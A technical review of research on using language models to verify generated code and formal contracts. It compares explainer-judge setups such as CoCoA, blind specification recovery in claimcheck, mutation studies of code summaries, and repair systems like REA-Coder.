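| Explainer | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
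| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 | 58.2 | 56.1 |

When GPT-4o-mini is both explainer and judge, replacing the explainer with Qwen2.5-7B lowers accuracy by 10 points, while replacing only the judge lowers it by 5 or 6. With Qwen2.5-7B as explainer, all three judges get almost the same accuracy, as one would expect if its explanations leave out the faults in the code. A limited budget is therefore better spent on the explainer.

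The F1 scores in the same experiment are harder to interpret. With explanations by Qwen2.5-7B, changing the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Llama-3.1-8B raised F1 from 44.6 to 57.2 but left accuracy unchanged, because Llama-3.1-8B judged more leniently.

The same doubt applies to the test of whether the explainer should see the requirement. On the HumanEval datasets, F1 was up to about 10% higher when the explainer saw it, which Patel and colleagues attribute to a better understanding of the code. But the explainer could also have borrowed from the requirement, a risk that blind recovery avoids. This could raise F1 too, because the judge would then accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. The false acceptance rates with and without the requirement would help to distinguish these two causes, but the comparison gives only F1.

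### Fewer rejections of correct code

CoCoA clearly rejects far fewer correct programs than CodeJudge. On DebugBench, CodeJudge with GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of about 40, which means it accepted only 25% to 33% of the correct programs, unless it did worse than guessing. CoCoA at level 3 accepted about 91%.

For a programmer whose code is mostly correct, how often a check rejects correct code can matter more than how many faults it misses. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct and the DebugBench rates apply. CodeJudge would reject at least 53 of the correct programs, and few people would keep using such a check. CoCoA would reject 7 or 8 correct programs and about 5 of the 20 faulty ones. Inspecting those 13 or so programs would reveal about twice as many faults as inspecting 13 picked at random, but CoCoA would still miss about 15 faulty programs.

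Newer models may not need a written explanation. Mahmud tested 12 current models as direct judges of hardware modules. According to Farrag's summary, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A model near 2% has few false rejections for an explanation to remove, and an explanation that leaves out details could make it miss more faults.

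Patel and colleagues also tested whether fewer false rejections help with repair. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each Python HumanEval program that the check had rejected, using the check's verdict and reasons. The *preservation rate* is the number of correct programs that stayed correct after rewriting, divided by the number of rewrites. With GPT-4o-mini as explainer and judge, the rate was 10.15 for CoCoA at level 2 and between 0.98 and 1.35 for three direct judges.

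The rate can exceed 1 because a program that the check accepts stays correct without a rewrite. The rate therefore mostly measures how rarely the check triggers a rewrite, and a check that accepted all but one program would score highest. Leaving working code alone is still a benefit.

The *recovery rate* is the number of faulty programs that became correct, divided by the number of rewrites. With GPT-4o-mini, CoCoA at level 2 reached 0.90, against 0.81 to 0.83 for the direct judges. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.63, against 0.75 to 0.85. Faulty programs that the check accepts are never rewritten, so they don't lower this rate. If CoCoA rejects 67% of the faulty programs, as the Python results imply, and 90% of the rewrites succeed, it repairs about 60% of the faulty programs. A stricter judge that rejected 95% and had a recovery rate of 0.82 would repair 78%, but it would also rewrite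 many more programs that already worked.

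## Whether model-written summaries report what code does: a mutation study

A wrong verdict from CoCoA can come from the explainer or the judge, and the published error rates combine the two. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) measured the recovery step by itself. They had a model summarise a program before and after they made one small change to it, then checked whether they could find the change by comparing the two summaries.

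The model wrote each summary in a fresh session, from only the code and the instruction "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", so it couldn't remember the other version. People compared the summaries, so a miss nearly always means that the change wasn't in them. The researchers used three kinds of mutation, illustrated here with program A, which counts live orders above 100 euros.

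| Mutation | What changes | Invented example for program A |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A statement disappears, appears twice or moves | `n += 1` disappears |
| Value | A constant or a parameter | `100` becomes `1000` |
| Decision | An arithmetic or logical operator | `>` becomes `>=`, which gives program D |

A statement mutation can remove a line, which can create a missing feature, or repeat one, which can create extra behaviour. The study reports the two together, so it doesn't show which one summaries fail to report more often.

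### GPT-4 on small and large programs

The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had largely written and the researchers had edited. Each program received 27 mutations, 324 in all. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the summaries. Two of the researchers independently judged every pair of summaries and agreed on 96.6% of them.

| Kind of program | Changes visible in the summaries | Share |
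|---|---|---|
| Single function | 62 of 81 | 76.5% |
| Single class | 27 of 81 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 23 of 81 | 28.4% |
| Several classes and threads | 14 of 81 | 17.3% |

A class groups data with the functions that work on it, and threads are parts of a program that run at the same time. The median program length was 60 lines for the visible changes and 116 lines for the others. The more complex programs tended to be longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of complexity and length. Each row covers only three programs, so one unusual program could change a row's result by many points.

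It made no difference whether the change was near the beginning, middle or end of the program. The kind of mutation had no significant effect overall, although it seemed to matter in some larger programs. In the single-class programs, the summaries showed 48% of the value changes but only 19% of the decision changes, the kind that turns program A into program D.

### GPT-5.2 on programs written by people

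The second experiment used 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a human-written collection meant to be harder than HumanEval and to stay out of training data. Khatib and colleagues made three mutated versions of each program, one for each kind of mutation. They gave the same 150 mutated programs to GPT-4 and to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 (the paper misdates the release to January).

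| Mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4's 49.3% is higher than its 38.9% average in the first experiment. Khatib and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler structure of these programs. However, most of these programs are single functions, and GPT-4 had reached 76.5% on single functions that it had largely written itself. Other people's code may have been harder for it to describe, or the tasks may have been less familiar.

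GPT-5.2 improved most on decision mutations and remained weakest on statement mutations, where it missed 12 of 50. This may be partly because some statement mutations remove code. Unlike a wrong number, a removed statement leaves nothing for the model to read, so the model can easily describe what such programs normally do instead.

In more than 48% of the cases in which GPT-5.2's summary showed the change, the summary also described it as an error, with words such as "bug" or "will crash". Such remarks would make the comparison step much easier, but the study doesn't report how often GPT-5.2 reported nonexistent bugs in the unchanged programs, so the rate of false rejections is unknown.

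### Summaries that are too general and summaries of the expected program

Some code changes are missing from the summary because it isn't detailed enough to include them. One program uses a union-find structure, which tracks which group each item belongs to. Each item points to a parent, and the item at the top of a group, its root, points to itself. The function `find` follows these pointers to the root and returns it.

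```python
def find(parent, i):
    if parent[i] == i:
        return i          # after the mutation: return
    return find(parent, parent[i])
```

After the mutation, `find` still reaches the root but returns nothing, and the rest of the program fails. GPT-4 described both versions as finding the root of the group and did not mention the return value in either description. Both descriptions are defensible, but comparing them could not reveal the fault.

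In other cases, the summary covers the changed line but describes the line that the model expected to find there.

| Program | Original code | Mutated code | GPT-4's description of the mutated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap, which keeps its smallest element first | `return self.heap[0]` | `return self.heap[-1]` | It returns the smallest element |
| Merge sort | `len(arr) > 1` | `len(arr) < 1` | It checks for a length greater than 1 |
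| Merge sort | `j += 1` | line removed | It increases the index |
| Hash map | `self.size / self.capacity` | `self.size * self.capacity` | It divides the size by the capacity |

These are standard algorithms, and GPT-4's training data probably included thousands of correct versions. The mutated heap function returns the last element, which is usually not the smallest. The merge sort in the second row leaves every non-empty list unchanged.

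A piece of text in the code can have the same effect. One function printed each customer's name and wallet balance. The mutated version printed the contents of the customer's shopping cart instead, but kept the label "Wallet: " in front. GPT-4 wrote that the function prints wallet balances.

Asking for more detail could help with the union-find summary, because the model read the code correctly but left something out. It is less likely to help with the heap or the wallet, where a longer summary could repeat the mistake. These mistakes are also more dangerous in a check, because a summary that describes the expected behaviour will usually agree with the requirement even when the program is faulty.

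### How many faults a check would lose

GPT-5.2's summaries did not reflect 22 of the 150 changes. Even a perfect comparison step would therefore miss about one fault in seven overall, and about one in four among statement mutations. If the comparison step succeeded nine times in ten, the check would catch about 77% of the faults. Because the sample is small, the true share of changes that show up in the summaries, for programs like these, could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 90%.

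The comparison step is also harder than the raters' task. The raters could compare a summary of the changed program with a summary of the correct one, but a check has only the requirement to compare against. One mutation made merge sort test for `len(arr) > 2` instead of `len(arr) > 1`. GPT-4 described the new test correctly, and the raters saw the difference. A requirement to sort a list doesn't mention any such test, so the comparison step would have to infer that a list of two elements now stays unsorted.

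Models that judge code directly seem to miss fewer faults. The newer models in Farrag's replication accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. They were given the requirement and asked to look for mistakes, whereas GPT-5.2 was asked only for an explanation. The programs and models also differ between the two studies, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how many more faults blind recovery misses.

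Nobody has published the same test for the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better than GPT-5.2. Khatib and colleagues didn't give GPT-5.2 the larger programs on which GPT-4 did worst. They expect its results to drop on those programs, though not as far as GPT-4's did. Recovering a separate specification for each function in a large program might keep the task closer to the one that models handle well, but it could miss faults in how the functions work together.

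### Names that repeat the requirement

The names in generated code often repeat the requirement, so they can reveal it to the recovering model even in blind recovery. Program B should leave out cancelled orders but doesn't. If the model that wrote it had named the function `count_uncancelled_orders`, a recovering model that relied on the name would report that the program leaves out cancelled orders, and the program would pass the check.

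The names in the code strongly influence summaries. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had four models summarise Python classes before and after replacing the names with meaningless ones. GPT-4o then scored each summary from 0 to 100 against a reference description. Scores for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and those for DeepSeek V3, the least affected model, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one program as Minesweeper from the version with the original names, but after they were replaced it described line by line how the program updates a grid.

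The second kind of description isn't necessarily worse for checking code. It stays closer to the code and may preserve a wrong operator, but it is harder to compare with a requirement for a game. Removing the names hardly changed the scores on short competition programs, where most names are single letters anyway.

Misleading names remove information and can also bias a model's reading of the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in a program with names from an unrelated one, leaving its behaviour unchanged. The models' outputs often shifted towards the meaning of the borrowed names, and neither special prompts nor further training removed the effect. The models were fairly old, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the borrowed names were more obviously wrong than a name that describes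 what the code should have done.

Stripping all names before recovery would remove this influence, but it could also make faults harder to detect. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with 24 random letters, most direct judges became more lenient. The share of faulty programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, recognised fell by 8 to 13 percentage points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Perhaps the faults were harder to see because the code was harder to read. None of these experiments measured how often a summary of renamed code still reflects the fault, which the designer of a check would need to know.

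### Comments, printed text and unused code

The "Wallet" label is an example of a wider weakness. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, by giving them a program and an input and asking for the output. This task requires a model to follow what the code does. The researchers then added material that left the returned result unchanged, and measured the average loss of accuracy when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

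| Change to the program | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading text in print statements | 13.3 |
| Plausible but false hints about the result | 11.1 |
| Unused code | 6.5 |
| Meaningless names | 4.6 |

A check could easily delete comments before the recovery step, and CoCoA's explainer sometimes leaves out false comments without being told to. But text that the program prints was almost as harmful, and a check can't delete it without changing what the program does. Letting the models reason step by step reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Models trained for long reasoning were even more robust, although contradictory text made them write two to three times as much.

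Unused code affects direct judges too. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to the top of each Python program, the share of faulty programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted rose from about 37% to 53%. A recovered specification would remove this distraction if it omitted the unused functions, but it could also wrongly describe them as part of the program's behaviour.

### Translating code into plain language by rule

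A summary loses details because the model chooses what to mention. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves most of that choice to fixed rules. It parses the Python code and turns each construct into an English-like sentence, keeping the conditions, loops and data flow. A model writes only short phrases for the parts that would otherwise be unreadable, such as library calls. This kind of translation should preserve the difference between `return i` and `return`.

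Yuan and colleagues examined 191 faults in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 203 in programs by Claude Opus 4.7, all written for the hard tasks of BigCodeBench. Two experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise 81.7% of DeepSeek's faults and 83.3% of Opus's from the translation alone. The rest mostly depended on details of Python or its libraries, such as what a library function does with a certain argument. For example, "compute the distance matrix" may faithfully describe a call that computes the wrong kind of distance.

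These faults arose naturally, so they represent the faults a check would have to handle in practice better than mutations do. But the programmers had seen the failed tests and error messages, which makes a fault easier to recognise than it would be for someone who didn't know it was there.

Between 44% and 47% of the recognisable faults came from gaps in the requirement. The model had filled a gap with a plausible choice of its own, for example by dropping records that the user wanted to keep. A good recovered specification would include that choice, but comparing it with the requirement couldn't show whether the choice was wrong.

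The line-by-line translation is precise, but it is nearly as long as the program, and Yuan and colleagues don't expect users to read all of it. A model compares it with the request piece by piece and highlights the suspicious lines. Using a model for this step brings back some of the errors that the rules were meant to avoid.

### Functions that depend on the rest of a project

Most code in real projects relies on code in other files, and a model given only one function has to infer what the others do. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4 each summarise 100 functions with such dependencies, and three people looked for errors in the 300 summaries. Of the errors, 35% were wrong descriptions of what the code does, often because the model had misread a dependency. Another 33% were statements about purpose or context that the code did not support. When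 a summary is checked against the requirement, an invented statement can look like extra behaviour and cause a false rejection, or match the requirement by chance and hide a missing feature.

A second model could check the summary against the code before the comparison step, but these automatic checks are still weak. Bae and colleagues compared scores from several of them with human ratings of summaries in which ChatGPT had inserted deliberate errors. On Python code, a plain model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings. Their own method, which looks up related code and checks the summary sentence by sentence, reached 0.50, but only 0.43 without the related code.

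Newer agents that can search a whole project also fill gaps with guesses. In *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), seven agents running on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, updated the user documentation of open-source projects. Of 1,267 updates, 36.6% contained technical inaccuracies, and in 33.1% the agent had missed decisive evidence and relied on plausible assumptions. User documentation has to guide readers as well as describe behaviour, so these rates don't carry over directly to recovered specifications. The lead author works for a company that makes documentation tools. Still, access to all the code didn't ensure that the agents read the relevant code.

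### Requirements that a model writes from existing code

*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing recovered specifications on whole projects. GPT-5.4-mini wrote requirements from the code of a student-built ride-hiring application and Mattermost's desktop messaging client, each with more than 20,000 lines. Doctoral students then judged whether the code implemented each requirement, using excerpts that another agent had selected.

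They found that the code did not implement 7 of the 114 requirements that the model had presented as implemented. Six of the 7 came from the student project. The 6% error rate is low but may not be reliable. As a control, the researchers had also told the model to write requirements that the code did not clearly implement, and the students judged 38 of these 41 to be implemented.

Korn and colleagues conclude that the model failed to follow this instruction. The students may also have agreed too readily when they saw a plausible requirement next to highlighted code. They accepted 145 of the 155 requirements in the two groups, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

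About a quarter of the 155 requirements had defects in their wording. The most common defect was combining several conditions or actions in one requirement, which makes it harder to compare with the code because the code may satisfy one part and not another. Eight requirements were ambiguous. People also found these defects hard to judge, and two rounds of ratings agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

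The students judged only the requirements the model had written, and nobody listed the behaviour it had left out. For a program that secretly logged customers' names, the model could have written requirements that were all true but never mentioned the log.

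## claimcheck: recovering the specification without seeing the requirement

CoCoA's explainer is normally given the requirement before it describes the code, while the models in the mutation study were not given one. In October 2026, Amster and colleagues compared the two approaches directly using claimcheck, a tool that reads formal contracts and mathematical theorem statements rather than program code.

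### What a proof leaves unchecked

A formal contract is a machine-checkable statement of what a function guarantees. It can contain a *precondition*, which must hold when the function starts, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it finishes. In the programming language Dafny, these begin with `requires` and `ensures`. Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition on every input the precondition allows. A successful proof covers more than any set of tests could, but it doesn't show that the contract matches what the person wanted.

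Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, and the postcondition is only that the output is in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this contract, because an empty list has nothing out of order, so the verifier would accept it. The contract lacks the condition that the output contains the same items as the input.

A contract can also contain a plain mistake. The requirement for a method called `remove_front` is to take the first element off the array `a` and return what is left as `c`. The precondition is that `a` isn't empty, and the postcondition is:

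```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

Dafny counts positions from 0 and excludes the end position of a slice, so `a[0..a.Length - 1]` contains everything except the last element. For the array `[4, 7, 9]`, the required result is `[7, 9]`, but the contract specifies `[4, 7]`. A program that removes the last element instead of the first would therefore pass verification.

claimcheck makes two model calls. In the recovery step, a model describes the contract in plain English without seeing the requirement. For this contract it wrote that `c` contains all elements of `a` except the last one. In the comparison step, another model receives the requirement and this description, but not the contract. It reported that the requirement removes the first element and the description removes the last.

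If the recovering model had seen the requirement first, it might have processed the slice only superficially and written that the method returns the array without its front element. Blind recovery is meant to prevent this. The name `remove_front` still reveals the method's goal, but the model described the slice correctly in this example.

### Rewritten items that keep their meaning

The test collection has 3,234 items, each pairing a requirement with a contract or theorem statement. The theorem statements formalise university-level competition problems in Lean 4, Isabelle and Rocq, three systems for checking mathematical proofs.

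| Language | Matching, original | Matching, rewritten | Not matching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 62 | 118 | 182 | 362 |
| Lean 4 | 293 | 338 | 665 | 1,296 |
| Isabelle | 285 | 325 | 310 | 920 |
| Rocq | 185 | 248 | 223 | 656 |

Researchers usually create mismatches by mutation, which damages one side of a matching pair. If every edited pair were a mismatch, a judge could score perfectly by recognising edits without understanding either text. Amster and colleagues therefore also edited matching pairs in ways that keep the meaning, and these pairs make up about a third of the collection. A judge that rejected every edited pair would now accept only 825 of the 1,854 matching pairs, and its macro recall would fall from 100% to 72%.

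One Dafny program swaps two integers. In its contract, `X` and `Y` are the starting values, and `x` and `y` are the final ones.

| Version | Requirement | Contract guarantees | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers. | `x == Y` and `y == X`, in two clauses | match |
| Rewritten | Swap two integers. | the same, merged into one clause | match |
| Requirement changed | Assign the second integer to the first integer. | as in the original | mismatch |
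| Contract weakened | Swap two integers. | a swap, but only when `X` is 0 | mismatch |
| Contract and code changed | Swap two integers. | `x == X` and `y == Y`, so nothing changes | mismatch |

The weakened contract is missing a feature because it covers only some inputs. With the changed requirement, the contract has extra behaviour because it also changes the second integer. claimcheck checks whether the two texts express the same guarantee, so it should reject both. The published results don't report missing features and extra behaviour separately.

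Each rewrite in the collection must preserve the original's meaning. For Dafny and Lean, the researchers kept a rewrite only if the system could prove it equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used logical rules that hold for any statement, such as adding a double negation or the words "and true".

### Fewer false rejections, but more missed faults on Lean

Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, compared them with the requirements. Sonnet was also the direct judge, which answered yes or no in a single call. One version of this judge received the same hints as claimcheck's comparison step, a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The table gives macro recall in percent.

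| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judging with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The hints alone add 3 to 5 points, and claimcheck adds another 4.2 to 6.0. The version with hints is the fairer comparison, because the hints describe the kinds of rewrite in the test.

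Most of the gain comes from fewer false rejections, on both original and rewritten items. The published figures for Lean and Dafny are enough to calculate both error rates.

| | False rejection, direct with hints | False rejection, claimcheck | False acceptance, direct with hints | False acceptance, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 29.5% | 12.6% | 4.1% | 11.6% |
| Dafny | 14.4% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 5.5% |

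On Dafny, claimcheck rejected fewer matching statements and detected more mismatches. On Lean, it rejected far fewer matching statements, but the share of mismatches it detected fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, so it missed almost three times as many.

The subtler faults probably account for most of those misses. Of the 665 Lean mismatches, 293 negate the whole statement, which should be easy to notice. If both methods caught all of these, claimcheck missed about 21% of the remaining 372 and the direct judge about 7%. The 372 include 114 loosened or tightened inequalities, the kind of change that makes program D count orders of exactly 100 euros. Amster and colleagues don't report detection by type of change, so this explanation of the misses is a guess. In Isabelle and Rocq, negations make up 92% and 83% of the mismatches, so the small loss of detection there, at most 3.3 points, is weak evidence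 about subtle faults.

Whether the trade-off on Lean is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If both do equal harm, claimcheck is better as long as fewer than about 69% of the statements are faulty. If a false acceptance does ten times as much harm, the limit drops to about 18%. A false acceptance could realistically do a lot of harm, since people tend to trust code that comes with a formal proof.

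### Removing one part at a time

Amster and colleagues changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- When the recovering model also saw the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Detection of mismatches fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while acceptance of matching items held steady or rose.
- When the comparing model also saw the contract or theorem statement, macro recall fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points. False rejections rose by 9.9 to 12.0 points on the three theorem languages and by 2.8 on Dafny.
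- When the comparing model saw the formal text but no recovered description, macro recall fell by a further 2.8 to 6.0 points and ended below that of direct judging with hints.
- When the researchers left some of the rewrites used in the test out of the hints, macro recall moved by at most 0.8 points.

The first result is the best available evidence for blind recovery. When the recovering model could see the requirement, its descriptions agreed with the requirement more often, including when the contract didn't. This is the change in errors one would expect if the model had borrowed from the requirement.

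The second result is more surprising, because the comparing model should be able to correct a bad description when it has the formal text. Perhaps the notation led Sonnet to raise more objections. Many judges of ordinary code also reported faults in correct programs.

The comparison has a gap because the prompts for direct judging didn't tell Sonnet to reason before answering, while claimcheck writes a description before every verdict. Mahmud found that reasoning before the verdict sharply reduced false rejections in weaker models, so reasoning first might have given the direct judge some of the same benefit.

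Patel and colleagues found that showing CoCoA's explainer the task raised F1. This is compatible with the result on blind recovery, because a description influenced by the requirement could improve F1 and still let more faults through.

### When a stronger model judges directly

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges from 2026 and kept Haiku as the recovering model. These runs used the less accurate version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the formal text. The table gives macro recall for Lean and Dafny.

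| Judge | Lean, direct | Lean, direct with hints | Lean, claimcheck | Dafny, direct | Dafny, direct with hints | Dafny, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

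DeepSeek did barely better than guessing when it judged Lean statements directly, and the recovered descriptions raised its score by 27 points. Gemini showed no clear gain, since its score with claimcheck was within one point of its score when judging directly with hints in all four languages. Using Gemini for the recovery step as well made little difference.

Switching to a stronger judge also helped more than adding a recovery step. With hints, Gemini's direct judging beat the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet in every language. Someone who can use a model like Gemini to judge short formal statements therefore has little reason to add a recovery step for accuracy alone. The recovered description can still help a person understand a verdict, and the method remains useful for anyone limited to a weaker model.

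This doesn't settle the matter. Nobody has published results for Gemini as a judge that sees only the two English texts, the version that worked best with Sonnet. The test may also be too easy to show a difference between strong methods, as Amster and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) planted errors in Lean statements, and a direct judge detected only 63.3% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with Sonnet's 95.9%, because the judges and the errors differ, but it suggests that harder tests are possible. On longer or harder statements, even a strong judge might benefit from a recovered description.

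### A test in which back-translation lost

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Mathesis*. They had models translate Chinese university entrance exam problems into Lean, then compared ways of checking the translations against human labels. Each method used DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. Back-translation, their version of specification recovery, describes the Lean statement in words and compares that description with the problem. Another method, LeanScorer, lists the problem's conditions and conclusions and checks each against the Lean statement.

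The last two columns of the table follow from precision and recall, with a faithful translation as the positive class. Yu and colleagues appear to use the terms this way.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faithful translations accepted, out of 100 | Unfaithful ones accepted, per 100 faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 100 | 37 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 50 | 4 |
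| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 89 | 6 |

Direct judging easily beats back-translation on F1, but it accepted about ten times as many unfaithful translations. Yu and colleagues don't report how many unfaithful translations the test contained. If there were 37 for every 100 faithful ones, the direct judge accepted every translation, and its macro recall was 50% against 70% for back-translation. Back-translation has the higher macro recall if there were fewer than about 66 per 100 faithful ones. The choice of measure could therefore account for the different ranking.

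It can't explain why back-translation rejected half of the faithful translations, when claimcheck's main benefit was fewer false rejections. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, and its descriptions may have been less accurate. Claimcheck's comparing model also had a list of harmless differences, and Amster and colleagues had removed an earlier instruction to be strict. The exam problems can also be long. If a problem had ten conditions, each with an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, a check would reject 52% of faithful translations. No experiment has separated these explanations.

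LeanScorer beat both other methods on F1 without a recovery step. It rates each condition as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one, and rejects the translation if any condition has a major inconsistency. The middle rating lets it tolerate small differences in form. Dividing the requirement into parts may therefore do much of what recovery is meant to do. Amster and colleagues did not include such a judge in their comparison.

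Another finding gives reason not to trust back-translation too readily. *SemantEq* (2026) reports that in 2025 Yousefzadeh and Cao found that a judge based on back-translation often disagreed with manual review on miniF2F, a collection of formalised competition problems.

### Comparing clause by clause

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, first asked a model whether a back-translation and the original were equivalent, but the model was too sensitive to differences in phrasing. Their tool, Monty, instead matches the two texts clause by clause in both directions.

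Monty works with assertions, which are conditions that a program can test while it runs. A model turns a requirement for a Java method into five candidate assertions and then describes each one in English. A judge scores how well the clauses of the description match those of the requirement on a scale from −1 to 1, and Monty discards candidates whose average over eight scores is below 0.6. The prompt permits minor additions, such as explicit bounds or edge-case handling, which partly settles what counts as extra behaviour.

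One requirement is that after an insertion at a valid index, the list must contain the inserted element at that index. A candidate that covered only indexes below the list's old size scored 0.525 because it left out insertion at the end. Another candidate fails with an error if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. Its description stated only that the element at the index "equals" the inserted one, so the comparison step couldn't find the fault and the candidate scored a perfect 1.0. Monty caught it by running the assertion.

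With GPT-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, Liu and colleagues measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct judging, with the method's documentation | 0.622 |
| Description, simple comparison | 0.610 |
| Description, clauses in both directions | 0.618 |
| Description, clauses in both directions, with documentation | 0.659 |

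Describing the assertion was not enough to beat direct judging. The full method did somewhat better, but it was still far from reliable.

Stronger models again had less room to improve. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a correct assertion on its first attempt for 87 of 96 tasks. With the full Monty process, which also runs the assertions on generated inputs, it returned a correct one for 88.

### From contracts to ordinary code

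claimcheck's Dafny items come from Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, who also tested recovery from code. Clover checks whether a program's code, contract and written description agree. In five of its six checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and the sixth is an ordinary Dafny proof. Two of the checks recover a description, one from the contract and the other from the code, so they show how recovery performs on both forms of the same 60 textbook programs. The table gives the number of programs that each check rejected.

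| What the researchers changed | Description recovered from the contract | Description recovered from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| The requirement | 42 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| The contract and the code | 42 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

Recovery from code found these faults at least as well as recovery from contracts. But the programs were very short, and the check was lenient because it passed if any of three descriptions matched. Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions and additions when the two texts did not contradict each other. Missing features and extra behaviour often produce differences of this kind.

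Clover's full set of six checks accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 faulty versions. Much of this strictness came from a check that uses proof instead of text comparison. GPT-4 writes a new contract from the requirement, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the existing one. On 33 suitable programs from another collection, Clover rejected nine, six of which were wrong.

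The case for blind recovery probably applies to ordinary code too, because a model that sees the requirement can borrow from it no matter what the model is describing. This is an inference, since nobody has measured both error rates for blind and informed recovery on the same programs. Names in the code can also reveal the requirement to a model that hasn't been shown it.

The size of claimcheck's gain is less likely to carry over to code. A contract already states the result, so describing it is mostly translation, but a model describing code has to work out the result from loops and changing variables. When a single change was made to a short Python program, GPT-5.2's summary failed to reflect it about 15% of the time. Because summaries can miss such details, hiding the code from the comparing model could do more harm than hiding the contract did.

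Contracts also leave out much of what code does. A contract for the order-counting example might guarantee only that the function returns the right number. Program C satisfies that contract even though it also writes customers' names to a log, so it would pass both the proof and claimcheck.

The rewritten test items would also be useful for code. In most of CoCoA's datasets, the correct programs were originals and the faulty ones were edited copies, so a judge could gain accuracy by noticing signs of editing. Adding edited programs that still work, such as program E, would remove that advantage. Proving that two Python programs always behave alike is harder than proving two short contracts equivalent, but some edits, such as consistently renaming a local variable, preserve behavior in nearly all programs.

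## REA-Coder and Specine: using the recovered specification to repair code

claimcheck ends with a verdict. REA-Coder and Specine instead use recovery to find out what a model misunderstood, so that it can write the code again from a clearer requirement. Both systems run tests to decide whether the code needs repair at all. In both, one language model does every job, from writing the code to comparing the texts.

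### Filling gaps in the requirement

REA-Coder comes from *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Before writing any code, the model writes up to 20 questions about the requirement, with reference answers, then answers the questions itself. Where an answer differs from the reference, REA-Coder adds a clarification to the requirement without changing the original text.

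The model then writes a program, which REA-Coder runs on the public tests that come with the task. If the program passes them all, the process ends. If it fails any of them, masking begins:

1. The model hides some important parts of the requirement.
2. It reads the code and fills the gaps.
3. It compares each restored part with the original and reports whether the two agree, how they differ and what is missing.
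4. The differences become new questions, and the process starts again, for at most ten rounds.

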